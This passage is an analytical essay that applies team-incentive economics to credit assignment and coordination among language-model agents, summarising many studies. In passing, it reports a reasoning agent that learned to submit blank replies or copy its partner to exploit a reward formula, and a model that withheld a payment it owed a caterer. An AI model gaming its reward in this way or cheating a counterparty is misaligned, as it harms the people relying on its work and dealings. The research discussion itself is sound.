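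More detailed measurement can also help. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that when each member chooses one kind of effort, a two-member team that measures its output in three different ways can generally be efficient and still share everything among its members. Larger teams need only two measures. Members who dislike risk can agree to what Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is too low. The money stays in the team, but the risk of punishment discourages members from slacking.

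### Accounting from the centre

Machine learning has a version of the same problem, called credit assignment, which is working out how much each component contributed to a result. In neural networks, backpropagation solves it by calculating derivatives, using the same arithmetic as the internal market used to price flour and fertiliser.

Training then adjusts each of the network's internal numbers according to its effect on the whole network's error. In the example with two components, the derivative of the surplus with respect to e₁ is 1 − e₁, which is the rate at which the surplus rises with e₁. When both efforts are 0.5, this rate is 0.5, so training would raise e₁ until it reached 1. Nobody has to divide the output among the components, because they receive adjustments instead of pay.

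This kind of accounting requires access to every step between a component and the result, and it requires that small changes have small effects. A team of language models that send each other messages doesn't meet the second condition, because an agent can write "add" or "multiply" but not a word 1% of the way from one to the other.

A designer could instead give every component the whole team's score as its reward. In the example, each component would then get e₁ + e₂ minus its own cost, and each would choose an effort of 1. The rewards would add up to 4, although output is only 2. A firm could not pay out twice what it produces, but a training program can assign rewards that large because a reward is only a number that determines how much to adjust a component. There is also no outsider who profits when the team fails. Holmström's constraint therefore need not hold inside a machine.

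The remaining problem is one of learning rather than motivation. Suppose ten components each try random changes that raise or lower the team's score by 1. Each component then causes only a tenth of the variation in the score, so it may need many runs to find out which of its changes helped.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains that an extra signal is valuable only if it adds information about what the agent did. For example, if a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the insurer should make the householder pay a fixed amount after any burglary, however large the loss. Other people's results can also be informative, because they help separate skill from luck. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981), an early version of the 1982 paper, adds that competition between team members is useful only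 as a source of information. By this reasoning, an internal market is worth running only if its prices reveal something about the components that the designer can't learn more easily in another way.

### Two ways to divide the credit

One can estimate a component's contribution by removing it. Suppose an AI system uses three modules to produce reports: a writer, a researcher and an editor. The writer alone scores 4, the writer and researcher score 10, the writer and editor score 6, and all three score 12. Without the writer there is no report, so the score is 0.

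A difference reward is the team's score minus the score it would have had without the component, or with some default action in its place. Here the writer gets 12 − 0 = 12, the researcher gets 12 − 6 = 6, and the editor gets 12 − 10 = 2. These rewards add up to 20, more than the team's score of 12, because the writer and the researcher each get full credit for the part of the score that requires both of them.

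The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this double counting. A module's Shapley value is how much it adds when the modules join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | Writer adds | Researcher adds | Editor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer, researcher, editor | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Writer, editor, researcher | 4 | 6 | 2 |
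| Researcher, writer, editor | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Researcher, editor, writer | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Editor, writer, researcher | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Editor, researcher, writer | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The credits add up to the full 12. Game theorists call this property efficiency, which is distinct from Pareto efficiency. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists two other properties. Equal contributors get equal credit, and a component that never changes the result gets none.

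Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation because it requires a score for every possible combination of components. If testing each combination took a minute, the 1,024 combinations of ten components would take about 17 hours, and the more than one billion combinations of thirty would take about 2,000 years. Difference rewards for thirty components would need only 31 tests. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats each action in a sequence as a separate player. Ten actions can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so the method uses a sample of alternative sequences.

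Fairness and good incentives can also conflict. Suppose the two components in Holmström's example produce e₁ + e₂ if both take part and nothing otherwise. The Shapley value gives each component half of the output, so both choose an effort of 0.5 and the surplus is 0.75 again. A difference reward gives each component the whole output, so both choose an effort of 1. If the contributions add up instead, both methods credit each component with what it produced and lead to efficient efforts. Holmström's theorem doesn't rule this out, because credit then depends on each component's own output and not only on the total.

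Difference rewards can mislead when components duplicate each other. If either of two people could lift a load alone, removing one changes nothing, so each gets a reward of 0. A training program that relied on these rewards might treat both as unnecessary, even though one of them is needed.

A designer also can't hand out more reward than the team has earned if components can spend their rewards, which is why the Hayek machine had to conserve money. Computing time is just as limited, since the same hour on a machine can't go to two modules. When difference rewards add up to more than the team has earned, a designer can use them to train components, but not as a currency for components to trade.

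### From difference rewards to language models

Researchers have used difference rewards to train teams of artificial agents since around 2001. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which compares an agent's action with the other actions it might have taken while its teammates' actions stay the same. Suppose an agent moves left half the time, moves right a quarter of the time and otherwise stays put. If the predicted team scores are 10, 4 and 4, the weighted average is 7, so moving left gets a credit of 3 and each alternative gets −3. A separate network, called a critic, predicts the scores because COMA doesn't replay the situation with each alternative.

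COMA can compare every possible action when there are only a few. A language model's action may be a whole page of text, so newer methods compare only a sample of possible messages. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 56 credit assignment methods for language models.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, used replay instead of prediction. If the agents read only a shared transcript, one can rewind it to any message, substitute a different one, and let the team finish again. Suppose one agent writes a plan and another follows it. If the original plan leads to the right answer in three of four replays and an alternative does so in one of four, the original gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

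Chen and colleagues tested the method, called C3, on mathematics problems. They ranked alternative messages by how well the team did in 16 replays of each, then compared this ranking with those from methods that needed less computation. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, C3 scored 0.69 with only four replays, while a critic scored 0.29. Rankings from two separate sets of 16 replays scored only 0.73 against each other, so C3 was close to the best score that could be expected. They then trained a two-agent team with three different signals.

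| Training signal | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critic's predictions | 69.3% | 3.3% | 92.9% |
| The same score for every message | 74.5% | 5.3% | 93.4% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 8.0% | 93.4% |

Better measurement made a large difference on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, but none on GSM8K, where the team already did well without it. Replaying can also take fewer messages than starting over each time, since two plans with four solutions each require 10 messages and eight separate attempts require 16.

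Measurement got much harder in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the replays of the first message into two halves and compared how the two halves ranked the alternatives. Agreement was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.16 for three, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. It was so low in the ten-agent chain mainly because the first message hardly affected the final answer. By the paper's formula, ranking the ten-agent chain's messages as reliably as the two-agent chain's would take roughly 60 times as many replays.

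### Removing an agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to the original difference reward. One agent, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and another, the Solver, gives the answer. To find the Thinker's credit, the researchers compare the Solver's results with those it gets when answering alone. They can't remove the Solver in the same way, because there would be no answer, so they base its reward on a combination of its results with and without the Thinker's help.

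On MATH500, this method raised accuracy by 1 to 2.2 points over a shared reward for each of four base models. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, three models improved by 10 to 15 points, but the fourth fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used more computation than the shared reward, so better credit assignment may not explain all of the improvements.

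Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not the value of what it wrote. A Thinker might get credit for a mediocre plan because any plan is better than none. That credit doesn't affect which of its plans ranks highest, but it distorts comparisons between agents, and extra replays don't correct this.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* also tested an alternative that takes less compute, in which the two agents rate themselves and each other. An outside check still determines whether the answer is right, and the ratings shift the reward only slightly. A higher self-rating gives an agent more of the credit for a right answer and more of the blame for a wrong one. With one model, the ratings raised MATH500 accuracy from 57.8% to 59.2%, as much as removing the Thinker did. With another, accuracy was 87% with or without the ratings.

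*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) assigns credit among a planner and the workers it gives tasks to, which have search tools. Its method, SHARP, is partly named after the Shapley value, but it calculates a worker's credit as the team's result minus the result without that worker. SHARP averaged 32.56 across four sets of research questions, compared with 30.81 for the best rival method. On one set, crediting only the planner raised accuracy from 47% to 47.6%, crediting only the workers raised it to 48%, and crediting both raised it to 50.76%.

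By the paper's measure, SHARP cut the share of harmful workers from 5.48% to 4.4% and raised the share of useful ones from 11.03% to 12.96%. The other 83% or so made no difference. Most of the work may have been unnecessary, but two workers who found the same fact would also both count as useless, because removing either one would change nothing. A true Shapley value would give both some credit, so it would be a better guide to how many workers the team could do without.

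### Finding the culprit in a transcript

An agent's run can't always be replayed, because rewinding the transcript doesn't undo an email it sent or a purchase it made. An observer can then only judge from the record which component was responsible.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced Who&When in 2025, a test in which a model reads the transcript of a failed task and has to name the earliest step that caused the failure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the test on models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

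| | Short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Long transcripts (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Best score for naming the step | 52% | 39% |
| Best score for naming the agent | 67% | 82% |

Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, because one agent often takes many of the steps. Knowing the agent may be enough for a contract between components that withholds pay from whoever caused the failure, but a training program that has to correct the mistake needs the right step. Even on the long transcripts, though, the best model would have blamed the wrong agent almost one time in five.

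Part of the difficulty may be getting the answer out of the model. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of much smaller models as they read the transcripts. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short transcripts, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. So an observer with access to a component's internal states may learn things that aren't in its messages. Components of one machine can give each other this access more easily than two people lifting cargo can.

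### When a component can shirk

Components in Holmström's model hold back because effort is a burden for which the team doesn't compensate them. If effort were no burden, equal sharing would work, since every component would gain from a higher output. So a component can shirk in this sense only if its objective can diverge from the whole's.

An agent can contribute very little even when it shares its partner's reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a system in which one agent plans and another does the reasoning. Both are the same model with different instructions, and they receive the same reward. During training, the reasoning agent began to submit blank replies or copy what the planner had written. Training slightly lowered the team's accuracy on MATH500, from 75% to 74.4%.

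Zhang and colleagues call such agents "lazy", but they traced much of the problem to the training formula, which divided each run's reward signal by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both end in the right answer, each turn gets half of the signal in the short run and a quarter in the long one. The formula therefore favours behaviour that shortens runs, such as blank replies. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. With further changes, including a measure of how much each step influenced the next, accuracy rose to 78.4%.

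"Shirking" would be misleading here, because the reasoning agent saved nothing by staying idle and had no separate reward to protect. Sharing the reward differently would have been the wrong way to fix the error in the formula.

The word "shirking" fits better when a component bears its own costs. In the market of language models that Qi and colleagues built, agents pay rent. If an agent also had to pay for each page it read, it would gain by skipping pages whenever the other agents bore most of the resulting loss. A designer who charges modules for computing time to prevent waste may therefore create the conflict that Holmström described. The players in CT-Bench could shirk for a similar reason, since each had instructions to maximise its own score.

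One can test for shirking by changing a component's incentives while keeping its abilities and training method fixed. If it does more when it receives the full value of its work, or less when effort takes more away from its own reward, it was probably shirking. If its behavior doesn't change, it more likely lacks the skill or has learned from a faulty signal.

Subagents in a person plausibly do have objectives of their own, but their contributions are harder to measure than those of software. A person can't repeat a week without the subagent that favours exercise and compare the results, but they can check whether they went for a run on Tuesday. This may be another reason people prefer simple rules about actions, such as "run three times a week", to agreements that reward each subagent for how much it improved their life.

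## Whether central control costs less than negotiation in AI systems

Finding a deal, negotiating it and checking who kept to it all take effort, but so does giving orders. Researchers can compare the two in AI systems built from several language-model agents by organising the same models in different ways and counting the tokens, or short pieces of text, that each arrangement reads and writes. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) applies Williamson's framework to these systems, and counts repeated background information and the work of keeping agents up to date with each other as internal transaction costs.

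The agents in these tests are separate runs of a model that send each other text. The parts of a single neural network exchange numbers directly, so the results apply to them only indirectly. In most of the tests the agents also share a goal, so the results concern the cost of dividing work and passing on information more than the cost of settling a conflict.

### One agent, a coordinator or peers

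Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In the single-agent setup, one agent did the whole task. In centralised teams, a coordinator divided the task among three subordinates and combined their results. In decentralised teams, three peers debated for up to three rounds. Independent agents worked without talking to each other, and the system simply put their answers together. Hybrid teams had a coordinator, but the subordinates could also talk to each other. The table gives average success rates on five of the six sets.

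| Task | Single agent | Independent | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations. Independent agents that didn't communicate gained about 20 points, compared with 28 for agents with a coordinator, so most of the coordinator's gain probably came from doing more research in parallel.

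Crafting is sequential. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the crafting to another, and checking the inventory to a third, although every agent could already see it. Chai warned of cases like this, where coordination takes more effort than the work itself.

Across all six sets, the single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, teams with a coordinator 46.3% and teams of peers 47.7%. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average. Teams with a coordinator took 27.7 and teams of peers took 26.1, so adding a coordinator did not save turns over discussion among peers.

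A coordinator's main advantage, the need for fewer messages, may not appear in small teams. Three peers who each message both of the others send six messages. A coordinator who gives three subordinates an order each and gets three reports back also needs six. With ten agents, the numbers are 90 and 20. Large teams can also reduce the number of messages in other ways. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, found that direct messages among programming agents at first grew almost with the square of the team's size, but levelled off in the largest teams as agents began to broadcast to everyone at once.

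Kim and colleagues say that they matched the arrangements at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other figures in the paper cast doubt on this. A single agent could take up to 10 steps, while three peers could take up to 27 between them. The single agent and the teams with a coordinator had nearly the same success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Extra work could therefore explain part of the teams' gain in financial analysis, but not their losses in crafting.

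### How mistakes spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused. Relative to a baseline of 1 for a single agent, the figure was 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for peers and 17.2 for independent agents. They attribute the coordinator's advantage to the fact that it checks results before combining them.

Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and the single agent on 53%, so these figures don't mean that independent agents got 17 times as many tasks wrong. Once the researchers controlled for other differences between the arrangements, the measure had no significant relation to performance. Teams with a coordinator also did better on a more direct measure, though by less. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 1.8% with a coordinator, 3.2% among peers and 12.4% in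 hybrid teams, where agents had to both follow orders and consult each other.

How agents are arranged can also affect which mistakes go uncorrected. In forecasting case studies, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes peer agents whose criticism made a correct minority give up its view. In a chain of agents, the later ones made confident forecasts without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

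### Tests with newer models

Kim and colleagues tested three later models on web research, with mixed results. The best team beat the single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each of the two Gemini 3 models. A team of peers did best with one Gemini model, while a team with a coordinator did best with the other.

The paper's rule of thumb is that adding agents helps if a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of tasks, and hurts if it solves more. The interaction behind this threshold is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the results coming from only six sets of tasks. The gain is also measured against the single agent's score, so it rises when that score falls by chance. For example, if a team scores 45% in two tests, but bad luck lowers the single agent's score from 45% to 35% in the second, the team's gain rises from 0 to 10 points, although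 the team is no better.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared a single agent with a team in which a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team shared one budget of output tokens, which the researchers based on the single agent's use.

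The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. In the 12 combinations that Yang and Shi used for their main estimate, it scored 28 points lower on average. It scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two combinations where the rule predicted a gain. Without a token limit, it tied at best, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

A flaw in the team's design may explain part of the loss. The coordinator planned without seeing descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent departed in some way from about three quarters of the coordinator's orders to change records. Like Brocas and Carrillo's planner, this coordinator had less information than the part it was directing. The result is stronger evidence against badly informed coordinators than against coordinators in general.

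A team should also have to beat a single model that uses the same amount of computation without discussion. The simplest method is to answer several times and take the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports an audit of nine earlier studies in which 53 of 123 teams that beat a single answer did not beat repeated answers. In one of those studies, single answers were right 67% of the time, debate among five agents reached 71.5%, and a vote on the agents' first answers, before debate, reached 74.7%. Debate looked helpful only because the comparison with single answers ignored the benefit of having five answers.

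*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also reports that one agent did at least as well as a team on questions that take several steps of reasoning, when both could use the same number of thinking tokens. The paper's explanation is that a message can't contain more information about the answer than its sender had, and may contain less.

The best evidence for a reversal comes from large teams with a lot of work to divide. In *Agensh* (2026), self-organising teams of GPT-5.6-Sol agents worked on five demanding software projects. After six hours, a single agent's software passed 19.3% of the tests on average, while software from teams of 8, 32 and 128 agents passed 20.7%, 26.5% and 28.8%. But 128 agents can do up to 768 agent-hours of work in six hours, so the experiment shows that larger teams can finish more work by a deadline, not that they do it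 at a lower cost.

Token use doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) analyses results that OpenAI published for the same model with 1, 4 and 16 agents. It estimates that 16 agents wrote about 4.5 times as many tokens as one on a set of security tasks and about 7.4 times as many on web research, but notes that so few results don't establish a general law.

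### Which costs cause the failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems. Human experts read records closely and identified 14 types of failure. Their agreement on how to apply these types scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then labelled the whole collection.

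The paper classifies 44.2% of the failures as problems with the system's design, 32.3% as misalignment between agents, and 23.5% as problems with checking the results. The 32.3% overstates the share due to coordination because it includes 13.2 percentage points for agents that acted against their own stated reasoning, which an agent working alone can also do.

The table below is an attempt to sort Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure types by transaction cost. They don't sort them this way themselves, and several types could reasonably go in another row.

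| Cost | Types of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Search and information | Not asking for clarification, withholding information | 8% |
| Negotiation | Ignoring another agent's input, stopping before agents have exchanged what they need | 8% |
| Measurement | Missing, incomplete or wrong checks | 17% |
| Enforcement | Breaking the task's requirements, leaving an assigned role, drifting off the task | 21% |
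| None of these | Repeating steps, losing or restarting the conversation, not knowing when to stop, acting against one's own reasoning | 46% |

On this sorting, nearly half of the failures have no clear connection with transaction costs. Even the failures sorted under enforcement differ from breaking a contract. GPT-5.6-Sol gained by withholding the last payment it owed a caterer, but an agent that drifts off its task usually gains nothing, so a lack of skill explains the drift at least as well.

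Search costs look small partly because the designers had already decided which agents would work together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes other failures that arise when agents work for different people and keep private information. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may find the right partner only if it words its request a certain way.

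Cemri and colleagues had no single-agent runs for comparison, so we can't tell from their percentages how many failures a central controller would have avoided. They did improve some systems by changing the agents' roles and the order of work while keeping the same model, which suggests that performance depends on how the agents are organised as well as on the model's ability.

Longer negotiation can prevent some mistakes. In *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026), agents bargained over which device should process incoming data. Bargaining for several rounds instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 71% to 88%, but used 53,452 tokens instead of 19,100. These percentages are rough because the test had only 25 cases.

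### Where steps depend on each other

Coase's and Williamson's reasoning implies that authority should work best when the steps of a task depend closely on each other. The crafting results support this only if authority means one agent doing all the work. A single agent succeeded 57% of the time, peers 33%, and a coordinator with subordinates 28%.

Limited context explains the single agent's advantage over the team just as well as central control does. A single agent sees everything it has done so far, while each member of a team sees only its own work and what the others report. If that is the reason, the single agent did better because nobody had to explain anything to it, and its power to give orders made no difference.

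Destefanis and Aste describe a clearer case of missing authority. In one of their tasks, eight agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 each programmed one step of a calculation. All ten attempts failed because the agents never settled whether to round the numbers at every step or only at the end. They discussed the question every time, but it concerned the boundary between two agents' steps, and neither agent had the right to decide it. In Coase's terms, they lacked a clear entitlement. One instruction from a controller could have settled the matter, and so could a rule giving the decision to whichever agent came last.

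In their other experiments, naming one agent as coordinator didn't reliably improve success. But the researchers told only that agent about its role, and the others didn't start sending their messages through it, so the experiments tested the effect of having the title more than the effect of having authority over the other agents.

### Where knowledge is dispersed

Separate parties should do best when a task divides easily and each party knows something the others don't. Financial analysis met only the first condition, because every agent could use the same sources. The coordinator also did slightly better than the peers, so the result supports dividing the work but not choosing negotiation over central control.

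Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents start with the same information, nothing they tell each other can add information about the answer, though discussion may still help by giving them more time to think. If they start with different information, they can gain by sharing it. Suppose three agents each see a different one of three coin tosses and must say whether the number of heads is odd. Any two of them can only guess, even if they share what they saw, but all three together can be certain.

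Agents often fail to use information that only one of them has. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a test in which each agent received shared facts and a private clue. With each of 15 models, groups often settled on a wrong answer even though their combined information was enough to find the right one. People have the same difficulty. Across 65 studies cited in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), groups spent much more time on what everybody already knew than on what only one member knew.

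In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each added a feature to the same program. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that added both features. They misjudged each other's plans and duplicated work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives an example in which one agent writes a function that returns a list and another writes code that expects a dictionary, a different data structure, so the program fails even though their changes don't overlap.

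These results seem to favour central control, but the experimenters gave the single agent both sets of instructions, so it never had to collect that knowledge itself. The results therefore don't test Hayek's argument for markets, which rests on the difficulty of collecting knowledge centrally.

### What a decisive comparison would need

*TeamGym* (2026) comes close to a suitable design. It gives all the important facts to a single model in one condition, divides them among several agents in a second, and buries each agent's facts in longer documents in a third. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much a group loses through communication, and comparing the last two shows how much more it loses when agents have to find the facts first.

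A comparison relevant to subagents would also need conflicting aims. For example, three copies of one model could plan a robot's deliveries, with one scored on speed, one on saving battery charge and one on handling parcels gently. The copies could work as peers with vetoes in some runs and under a coordinator in others, and a single agent with all three aims could do the planning in a third set. Researchers could list every possible plan beforehand and count how often each arrangement missed a plan that was better on all three scores.

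Comparing a debate with a single model at equal computation requires counting the tokens read as well as the tokens written. Suppose five agents debate for two rounds, each answer is as long as the question, and in the second round each agent reads the other four agents' answers. The agents write ten answers and read 20 answers from one another. By the formula in *PACE*, this uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers, so the debate should be compared with a single model that answers 20 times.

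The researchers could then vary how much of the budget each message uses. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of a given length against a fixed budget twice, once for writing it and once for reading it. In a team of ten, raising this amount should hurt peers more than a coordinator, because peers send more messages, but this may not hold in a team of three. The reports a central controller needs should also count against the budget, or it would again get everyone's knowledge without using any of it.

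Two further changes to the test would help separate the explanations. Using a model with a longer context window would show whether limited context was the problem. Giving all three agents the same goal would show how much of the cost came from conflict. If peers with the same goal still did as badly, their difficulty would be in passing on information, and better bargaining rules would help little.
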